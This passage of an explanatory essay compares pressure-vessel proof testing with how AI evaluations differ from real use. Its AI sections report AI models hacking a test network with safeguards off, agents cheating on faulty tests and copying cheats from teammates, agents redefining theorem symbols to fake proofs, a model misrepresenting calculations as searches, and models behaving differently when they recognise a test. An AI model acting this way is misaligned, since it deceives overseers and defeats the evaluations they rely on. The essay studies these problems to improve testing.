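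Repairs were worse, because repeated welding at one spot left a zone of extremely brittle metal and enough locked-in stress to crack it. The builders reduced this stress by hammering or rolling the repaired area, and later changed some parts back to the older alloy. Test samples 20 inches (51 cm) wide containing full-size repairs gave better evidence about a repair than any sample of plate, because they showed whether the surrounding weld could take up the load.

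A warm test also leaves out the forces caused by the tank shrinking as it cools. The hydrogen tank contracts when filled, but the two boosters on either side stay rigid, so the attachments load its rear dome. Otte describes room-temperature tests that mechanically applied 115 per cent of those forces to every hydrogen tank. Engineers could do the same for other thermal loads if they know where the loads act and how large they are.

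### Raising the pressure of a warm test

If the material does get weaker under service conditions, the crew can raise the test pressure to compensate. ECSS gives the formula

proof pressure = proof factor × ECF × maximum design pressure

where the ECF, or environmental correction factor, allows for the difference between the test environment and the service environment. It is generally the strength of the material at the test temperature divided by its strength at the temperature that governs the design. A part that gets weaker when hot has an ECF above 1 for a test at room temperature.

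For cold service, a factor based on strength can mislead. Most metals get stronger in the cold, so the calculated ECF is below 1. According to the ECSS standard, engineers do not usually apply values below 1, so the test pressure stays the same even if the metal's resistance to cracks has fallen. The standard allows for this by noting that other effects may matter, and that the factor for a test of a deliberately cracked article normally comes from fracture properties. An engineer who wants an ordinary proof test to screen for cracks needs to use the toughness ratio as well.

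Take a tank made from the rejected aluminium-lithium plate, with a maximum design pressure of 3 bar and an assumed proof factor of 1.25. Suppose the plate's yield strength is 15 per cent higher in the cold, and that the design pressure stresses the wall to 60 per cent of its room-temperature yield strength.

| Basis of the correction | ECF | Test pressure | Wall stress as a share of warm yield strength |
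|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.87, so taken as 1 | 3.75 bar | 75 per cent |
| Toughness | 1.18 | 4.4 bar | 89 per cent |

The uncorrected test already covers the cold service, but only by a small margin. The deepest crack it could leave behind is 90 per cent as deep as the one that would break the full tank. The correction lowers this to 64 per cent, leaving far more room for the crack to grow in service.

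Yielding limits how far the test pressure can be raised. The standard does not allow a proof test to cause detrimental deformation, and the wall has only its lower, room-temperature strength during the test. If the design pressure stressed the same wall to 70 per cent of yield, the corrected test would stress it to 103 per cent. The largest usable ECF would then be 1.14, which is too small for this plate. Welds may lower the limit further. Fusion welds in the Shuttle tank averaged 40 to 50 per cent of the strength of the plate, so the builders made the metal thicker along them.

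Ordinary steel soon reaches the limit. The poor-steel vessel in the earlier example needs an ECF of 1.49 for service at −20 °C. With a proof factor of 1.3, its wall stress during the test would be 267 MPa, about the yield strength of common carbon steel plate. For the tougher steel with a reference temperature of −30 °C, a test at 20 °C to cover service at −162 °C would need an ECF of about 5.9 and a stress more than three times yield. The Master Curve is unreliable at such low temperatures, but no plausible correction would make this test possible.

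The method therefore suits materials that lose only a modest part of their toughness, and it needs good measurements at both temperatures. ECSS requires engineers to make and test samples if reliable data do not exist. It leaves the customer and supplier to agree on another approach when no factor is adequate, for instance when temperature or strength varies steeply across a part.

### LNG tanks and the Cleveland disaster

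On 20 October 1944 a tank of liquefied natural gas broke at the East Ohio Gas Company's plant in Cleveland. The liquid ran into the streets and sewers, and its vapour caught fire. About 130 people died. The tank's inner shell was 3.5 per cent nickel steel, which engineers now generally use only down to about −100 °C. Investigators could not establish what started the fracture, but most later accounts blame the steel's brittleness at the temperature of the liquefied gas. Three older, spherical tanks of similar steel had stood at the plant since 1941, so a few years of successful use had not shown that the steel was safe.

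A water test could not have shown it either, because the steel would have been at least 160 °C warmer than in service. Water is about 2.2 times as dense as LNG, so even a test with the tank completely full would have covered service at −162 °C only if the steel kept at least 45 per cent of its toughness at that temperature. The plate of the Ashland tank was only 27 per cent as tough at −7 °C as at 41 °C, because it passed through its ductile-to-brittle transition between those temperatures. A steel that does the same between a water test and −162 °C could easily keep less than 45 per cent.

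Builders still test LNG tanks with water at ambient temperature, but the steel has changed. According to the Nickel Institute, a trade body, researchers presented a 9 per cent nickel steel in 1947 after Charpy tests at −196 °C, 34 °C colder than LNG. They compared the results with the 20 J that the ASME code then required of steels for other cold uses. Because small bars are a poor guide to large structures, in 1948 they also filled small model vessels with liquid nitrogen and struck them until they broke. The cold testing was thus done on samples and models, and each new tank relies on its steel being similar to the steel tested.

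The water test still checks the tank for leaks, weak welds and settling foundations, but it may not load the whole shell. If a tank will hold LNG 35 m deep at 450 kg per cubic metre, only 19.7 m of water is needed to load the bottom of the wall to 1.25 times its service pressure. Above a height of about 7 m, that water presses on the wall less than the LNG will, and above 19.7 m it does not touch the wall. Filling the tank completely would test every ring at more than twice its service load, but would require a stronger shell and foundations.

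The tank's first real trial in the cold comes when it goes into service. Operators spray in small amounts of LNG and let the vapour cool the steel by a few degrees an hour. At 5 °C an hour, cooling from ambient temperature takes about a day and a half. Operators use thermometers on the floor and wall to check whether one area is getting much colder than the next, since uneven shrinkage could load a weld more heavily than the liquid does. They fill the tank only after the bottom is cold, so a crack that opens before then would release far less gas than a crack in a full tank. But the stress from the liquid is also low at that stage, and a weld that survives the cooling may not carry its full load at low temperature until months later.

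## How do the conditions of AI evaluations differ from those of use?

The builder of an LNG tank hands it over before anyone has seen it carry a full load in the cold. AI developers similarly release a model based on tests, and people then give it tasks, tools and working conditions that the tests did not include.

Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions or write code. Developers call a model an agent when it can use tools, for example to run programs, and work through a long task by itself. An AI evaluation is a test of such a model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Behaviour evaluations measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, for example whether it cheats when it cannot finish a task honestly.

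Both kinds influence release decisions. The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and over the next two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems. Companies also run their own tests. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. When early tests of its Astra model could not rule out that level, the company stepped up the testing of its safeguards. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and released it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves the version that refuses fewer hacking requests for approved security users.

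A test is harsher than use if its conditions make a dangerous ability or bad behaviour more likely to appear, and milder if they make it less likely. A clean result is reassuring only if the test was bounding, meaning at least as harsh as use. A bad result from a harsher test may overstate the danger. For instance, the ammonia converter that broke in cold water might have run safely at 120 °C.

### Computing time and tools

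Evaluators call the effort to bring out everything a model can do "elicitation". Much of this effort is giving the model computing time, which they count in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. If a test stops the model sooner than a determined user would, its conditions are milder than those of actual use.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the token allowance affects evaluation results. They gave six models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. The models worked on up to 100 problems from each of five sets covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. When a model's record of its own work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999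 answers. After each answer, it was told whether it was right in one condition and received only an acknowledgement in the other. Each model made five attempts at every problem under each condition. The team also used existing results from two sets of hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the main results of this and related work. It measures the length of each hacking task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

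| Tasks | Budget | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 to 10 million tokens | Performance up about 25 per cent |
| Expert academic questions | 1 to 5 million tokens | Performance up about 22 per cent |
| Short hacking tasks, best models | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | Task length up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Medical conversations | Above the usual budget | No further gain |

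A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. The partial water test at Ashland had the same weakness, because the water never reached the flaw.

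Results on The Last Ones also show how much a single score can leave out. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported at the time that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. A test with one attempt per model would probably have recorded a failure for both.

Testing models with a small token budget can understate both the risk they pose and how fast it is growing. The error tends to grow as models improve, because newer models make better use of extra computing time. Using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had earlier estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. If the earlier estimate steepened by the same amount, the doubling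 time would be about three months.

It is also hard to know when a budget is large enough. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models kept getting further as their budgets rose, with no sign of levelling off. Progress was log-linear, so each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

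Few ordinary users would use 50 million tokens on one task, so a test with a large token budget can be harsher than typical use. A large budget is still the right choice when testing for dangerous abilities, because one determined attacker can do the harm. McFadyen and colleagues add that what people with few resources could achieve is a separate question, which can be tested with small budgets.

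A test can also be harsher than use if it tells the model whether its answer is right. Someone who asks a hard academic question usually does not know the answer, so they cannot tell the model to retry a wrong one. But a hacker quickly finds out whether an attack has worked, so such feedback is realistic in a hacking test.

Parts of the same study were milder than use because the models had no tools for the medical and academic questions, though many users would let them search for information or run code. AISI finds that extra computing time helps most where a model can check its own work. The flat medical scores may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the models, and a model with access to medical references might have kept improving.

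Longer reasoning may affect behaviour as well as ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often when they reason more, although the effect varied greatly in size between models. A behaviour test with little reasoning could therefore slightly understate how often models exploit flaws in use, just as a capability test with little reasoning understates what they can do.

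Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is harder for an evaluation to cover because it changes the model itself. Companies fine-tune models for particular jobs, and anyone who can download a model can train it to refuse less or to do better at a chosen task. Evaluating the original model with a larger token budget does not test for these changes. The closest parallel in a pressure vessel is a weld repair after the hydrotest, because the test result applies only to the vessel as it was before the repair.

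### A network that nobody defended

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) described a hacking test that differed from use in several ways. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), AISI wanted to see whether a model could find an attack path by itself in a network that had gone through a security review.

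GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated fault cut off the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Cost was not an obstacle, since Thesis9 reports a median cost of about $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Condition | In the test | In use | Model's chance of success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | On for the public, looser for approved users | Higher |
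| Starting point | Extra access to internal systems, by mistake | Often outside the network | Higher |
| Defenders | Automatic controls but no security team | Often a team that watches and responds | Higher |
| Internet | None | Usually available | Lower |
| Network | Fairly small, with no cloud systems or real users | Larger and more varied | Unclear |

Turning the safeguards off made the test harsher than public use, but this was deliberate and reasonable, because safeguards can fail and approved users get a version with fewer refusals. A test with every safeguard on could not have separated the model's skill from the effect of the safeguards. The safeguards still need separate testing, because the Zero Energy test did not measure how well they work.

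The extra access was a set-up error. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold inside the company. This made the test a stricter check for danger than intended, and it means the results don't show how often the models would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

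The models faced no security team, so their task was easier than a real break-in. Their success therefore does not show that they could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage while people tried to stop them. AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders for some time. In an earlier account, AISI noted that the ranges also did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so a model had no reason to avoid them. An attack that sets off alerts and still succeeds on such a range might fail within minutes at a company with good monitoring.

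AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, since they had no internet access and better prompting might have brought out more. But the results don't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against a real company, because the tests had no defenders and gave the models extra access. Both raised the success rate, and nobody has measured by how much.

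The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is good evidence of a high success rate on Zero Energy. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, and more runs there would narrow the estimate for Zero Energy without showing how the model would do on other networks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the result most like a passed hydrotest. The model had the same advantages as the other two and still did not get in, which is fairly reassuring about what it could do with a similar effort. But AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the outcome. The test may have been milder than use in the amount of effort it allowed, and one milder condition can be enough to make a reassuring result unreliable.

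### Agents that see each other's work

Researchers have mostly tested AI agents one at a time, but companies increasingly run them in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the difference in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were forbidden to work around the tests and asked to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer required to pass. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

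When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier code, which the system had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A test of single agents would have missed most of this cheating because its conditions were much milder than those of use in a team.

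The gap between 4 and 94 per cent probably overstates the effect of seeing one cheat. Those figures appear to come from teams that produced their own records, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make an agent more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. The effect was still large when Vaid decided what each agent saw. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent in the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra.

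Much of the 44 per cent seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in a team with an empty record, who were not given it, cheated in 4 of 68. A small change in wording can therefore make a behaviour test far harsher, even for an agent working alone.

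Whether an agent has teammates may matter less than what it reads. Vaid showed some agents the accepted cheat as if it were their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 copied it. When it appeared as a teammate's work, all 84 did. Evaluators could probably catch most of this behaviour with a single agent if they gave it a realistic record of accepted work.

Seeing a cheat in the record led some agents to cheat even when the cheat had not been approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The effect also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. Although the second problem's record was empty, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. The effect almost disappeared when a new agent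 took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels on any agent's work. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether the same networks revealed cheating depended on the problem used.

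The results also varied with the model. About four-fifths of the agents were sessions of gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so evaluators cannot safely infer from one set-up which company's models are less likely to copy a cheat.

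### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes tell from its instructions or surroundings that it is being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike a steel vessel, which responds to a load the same way whether or not the load is a test, the model may then behave differently than it would in use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and a larger budget or more realistic tools would not correct this.

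The simplest measurement is to check what the model writes for remarks about being tested. In one 2026 case, an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) takes the case from a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

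Such remarks were very rare in other measurements. Heidari and colleagues gave six downloadable models 1,000 questions from a test of honesty and sampled three answers to each. Another model graded every answer for signs of awareness of being tested, and found none in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also reports that frontier models mentioned a test extremely rarely, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of one without mentioning it.

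Part of the spread in reported rates comes from how researchers count. Heidari and colleagues told their grading model to choose the lower category whenever it was unsure. The instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) are broader and count hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", as well as comments about being in a sandbox, an isolated system for running programs safely. Access to the models' reasoning also varies. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limits its analysis of stated awareness to certain models because the reasoning of the others was often hidden or available only as a summary. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition behind it and the kind of text the researchers could read.

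A second method uses the model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two as a scale, called a probe, to score ordinary conversations and questions from the honesty test. Given a random conversation and a random test question, the probe at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

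This suggests that models can carry information about being tested without mentioning it. Across individual questions, the probe's reading barely correlated with the model's remarks (below 0.19 in every model). But the evidence from the probe is modest. Choosing the best layer makes the result look stronger than it is, and benchmark questions differ from everyday conversations in style and subject as well as in purpose, so the probe may partly be detecting style and subject.

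Training affects awareness too. Olmo's developers publish a copy of each model from every stage of training. In the larger of the two models, 0.9 per cent of answers contained some sign of awareness before the model learned to follow instructions, and 6.1 per cent did at the final stage. An evaluation of an early copy could therefore miss a tendency that the released model has.

These measurements matter mainly if awareness affects behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have the first without the second. In a third, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised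 a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The third study shows that the problem is possible and sometimes correctable, but not how often it arises without such training.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its style more than its performance. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, wrote over 1,000 more characters per answer when the prompt looked like an evaluation. Its accuracy fell by the equivalent of one answer in 24 at one reasoning level and rose by two in 24 at another, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

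When a model does behave differently in a test, it can behave either better or worse than in use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal sense of being tested. In one example, the model carried out a harmful request only after they had weakened that sense, so an ordinary test would have been milder than use. In another, it refused at first and complied once they had strengthened it. The model sometimes reasoned that requests were purely hypothetical, which may explain why it saw no harm in complying. For a model like that, an obviously artificial test would be harsher than use.

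### Do contrived tests overstate bad behaviour?

Evaluators often build situations that strongly tempt a model to misbehave, and one criticism is that the results reflect the situation more than the model. Vaid's experiments are open to this criticism because no correct program could pass all the tests, the first cheat was usually one the experimenter had planted, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid acknowledges the last two as limits. Real software projects do contain faulty tests, but an agent seldom works where honest success is impossible and an officially approved solution that breaks the rules is in plain view.

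*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary work. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat or removed it. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in the rules for accepting work rather than in the code that agents see.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Vaid's Claude agents did not cheat either, so we cannot tell from Mawer's runs whether a more natural setting would have stopped the OpenAI models. Vaid's results also partly support Mawer's conclusion, since the sentence about acceptance had a large effect by itself. The most useful next experiment would be to run Mawer's project with the models that cheated most in Vaid's results.

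There are good replies to the criticism. The agents in Vaid's experiments had an honest alternative to cheating, because the instructions told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Claude did something similar by reporting the fault every time. Cheating also did not depend on a planted example. In teams that started with an empty record, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

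Artificial details can also make a test understate a problem. In one comparison, agents copied real cheats by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

Agents have also found and spread a cheat that nobody planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One agent discovered that the checking system let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, so it could turn an unproven statement into a trivially true one. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. This was still a research project, but the agents were doing the kind of work people want from them, and the shared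 library spread the cheat much as Vaid's records did.

The criticism applies most strongly when a contrived test is used to estimate how often something happens. The 94 per cent figure is not a forecast for any company's software team. A developer who read it as one might hold back a useful model, much as a test in water that is too cold can destroy a sound vessel. Vaid's second network problem, on which nobody cheated, would be just as misleading if used as a forecast.

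A contrived test is easier to defend when its purpose is to find out what a model might do, because realistic tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model cheated in 1.5 per cent of realistic tasks, a test of 200 runs would still miss the cheating about one time in 20. Over a million tasks, the same model would cheat about 15,000 times.

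## What can AI evaluation take from pressure-vessel practice?

To keep a vessel safe in the cold, engineers supplement the hydrotest with other measures. They mark the vessel with a minimum temperature, check the toughness of its steel separately, sometimes measure how that toughness changes between test and service, and recalculate the minimum temperature when conditions change. AI developers have a partial counterpart to each of these measures. The comparison is an analogy, since neither the European rules nor the company policies on AI testing mention pressure vessels, and it is closer for some measures than for others.

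The most detailed rules, which apply to the most capable models, are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item, reports 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

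### A nameplate for a test result

An AI model could come with a statement of the conditions it was tested under, much as a pressure vessel has its limits on a nameplate. The statement might read "no successful break-in with 10 million tokens, five attempts, no internet access and safeguards off." Anyone planning to give the model 50 million tokens would then know that the result did not cover their use.

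The code comes close to requiring this. When a company releases a model, it must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how the company ran each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities. Under the code, results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and the code suggests that companies show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

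The test conditions must also meet minimum standards. The company must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. It must also test the model with the tools and software it expects people to use, taking into account products it is only considering and known uses of similar models. A test with a small token budget would therefore not meet these standards if likely attackers could use a larger one.

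Companies have begun to do some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to documenting the conditions under which its justification may lapse, and treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported methods with the code's standard. For example, one developer reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests.

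AI evaluation mainly lacks a limit that users can read. A pressure vessel's nameplate shows its limits to the operator and the inspector. An AI company sends its full report to the AI Office, and has to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A business that connects the model to new tools may never learn that it has gone beyond the tested conditions. Publishing the token budget, number of attempts, tools and safeguards next to each result would take little effort.

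Someone must also keep use of the model within the limit. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cap the number of tokens or withhold a tool, much as an operator keeps the pressure down until the steel is warm. Once people can download the model, the developer can no longer enforce those restrictions, so the tests have to cover whatever a capable user might do with it.

### Evidence from outside the test

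Some evidence about AI models is independent of their test scores, much as the toughness requirement for steel is independent of the pressure test. The code requires companies to gather information from sources such as incident records, forecasts, expert interviews and reviews of training data. Much of this information is about AI models in general, so it is more like knowing a steel's grade than testing the actual plate.

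Companies can also observe how their models perform in the company's own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to reach it is for research to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company use its own progress in speeding up research with AI as evidence about the same ability, on the grounds that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into using AI this way than the company does.

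Measurements of how much a model speeds up research come from real work, so nobody has to ask whether a test was realistic. But they are only possible once the speedup is already happening. Steel samples in a nuclear reactor give earlier warning, because they become brittle before the vessel wall does.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is closer to cutting a test bar from the plate. Anthropic plans to make it a meaningful part of its alignment assessments. Under the code, evaluation teams should have access to a model's internal activity where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 working days as long enough for most evaluations.

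Measurements made inside a model do not yet support anything like a Charpy requirement. The American tank standard's 15 foot-pound requirement is useful because engineers have compared Charpy energies with the behaviour of steel in many real fractures. Neither the code nor Anthropic's policy sets a pass mark for anything measured inside a model, and Heidari and colleagues' probe for evaluation awareness was only modestly accurate. Such readings can give a reason to investigate a model, but they are too weak to justify releasing one whose tests were milder than the conditions it will face in use.

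### Comparing forecasts with real use

For the Shuttle tank, engineers measured toughness both warm and cold, so they knew how far they could trust a warm test. OpenAI has started to compare tests with use in a similar way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and try it on the company's GPT-5 series.

The team takes real conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the team checks after release by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

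According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 bad replies in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

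A developer could turn these errors into a margin, as engineers do with test pressure. If it will accept 10 bad replies in 100,000, it would need a forecast below about 7 in 100,000 to allow for the typical error, and below about 0.5 to allow for the worst. The code requires a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements, but doesn't specify a figure. Measured errors like these would be a better basis for setting one than judgement alone.

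Williams and colleagues also separate the error into two parts. After release, they run the simulation again with conversations from the new model's own period of use. This gives a third rate, the re-run rate, and

real rate / forecast = (real rate / re-run rate) × (re-run rate / forecast)

The first factor on the right measures how the simulated environment differs from the real one, and the second measures how far people's requests have changed. Most of the largest errors came from the first factor. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulation before release but can't see future requests.

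Over all 20 categories, the method was no more accurate on average than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, so it can't tell which of these two success rates applies to a given forecast.

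The simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Of the 13 large changes that both methods covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 and the difficult prompts 7. The team finalised its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, but it had updated the method after the model's release. The figures therefore show what the improved method can do, not exactly what OpenAI knew when it decided to release the model.

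The main study left out business accounts, other companies' products built on the models, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files. OpenAI tested agents separately, using 120,000 records of its employees' work with them. Another model imitated the agents' tools. At first, the judge mistook the simulated records for real ones only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original files and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

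Outside researchers can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. With 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat conversations were two to three years older than the use being forecast. OpenAI found that the forecasts were worst where use had changed most, especially in technical work and work by agents. A ratio measured on old conversations may not hold for new uses, just as the Shuttle's plate tests did not fully cover its colder hydrogen tank.

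All this concerns how models behave with ordinary users. It doesn't measure how well a hacking test predicts real attacks, because past conversations include few determined attackers and no record of what a stronger model would have let them do. The code requires monitoring after release, and suggests watching known malware and public forums. Test results could be compared with the attacks found this way, but only with those that someone detects and traces to a model.

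### When a change calls for a new assessment

Engineers work out a vessel's temperature limit again after a repair, a change of contents or a loss of toughness. The code and the companies' policies have similar triggers:

| Policy | Regular review | Events that call for a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes through further training, new tools, more computing time or new uses; serious incidents; doubts about whether the tests reflect use |
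| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the report | For example, further training that materially changes abilities, new uses that materially raise risk, or a serious incident |
| Google DeepMind | Checks on various versions after further training | A later version with meaningful gains that could undermine the earlier justification |
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of one that poses significantly greater risks |

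The code's list is the closest to engineering practice because it covers changes in use as well as in the model. If a company deliberately changes a model already on sale, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The code also provides for lighter tests between full assessments, at points the company defines, for example by time, computing power or user access. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may from time to time" run such tests.

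The event triggers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic depend mainly on a model becoming more capable or more dangerous. A trigger based only on such changes would not have prompted a review when the oil was changed at the Amer power station, because the tank and its steel were the same. It could also miss the change when people start to run an unchanged model in teams with a shared record. Other parts of the policies reduce this gap. Anthropic could pick up such a change in its regular reports within six months, and Google DeepMind draws on monitoring after release. Both companies have also signed the code, so its wider triggers apply to them in Europe.

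A second problem is how a company decides whether a change to a model is large enough to matter. Google DeepMind looks at the new version's size, training history, scores on general tests, and sometimes results on short versions of the danger tests. These checks could miss a change that shows up only under other conditions, just as a room-temperature test would have missed the benefit of the Shuttle plate's new heat treatment. A short check on a new model should therefore include a few cases far from the usual conditions, such as a long task with a large token budget.

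The decision also rests largely with the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes several changes in the latest version but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. By contrast, the code requires outside evaluators for most new models, unless a company can't find qualified ones.

It makes another exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no more than slightly higher than the old one on relevant short tests, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The engineer faced a similar question about whether one boiler drum's test could count for the other. The exception is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since lower scores are evidence of lower ability. The case for it is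 weaker for behaviour, because training may have given two models with similar scores different habits that nobody has noticed, just as two drums of the same steel may have different cracks.

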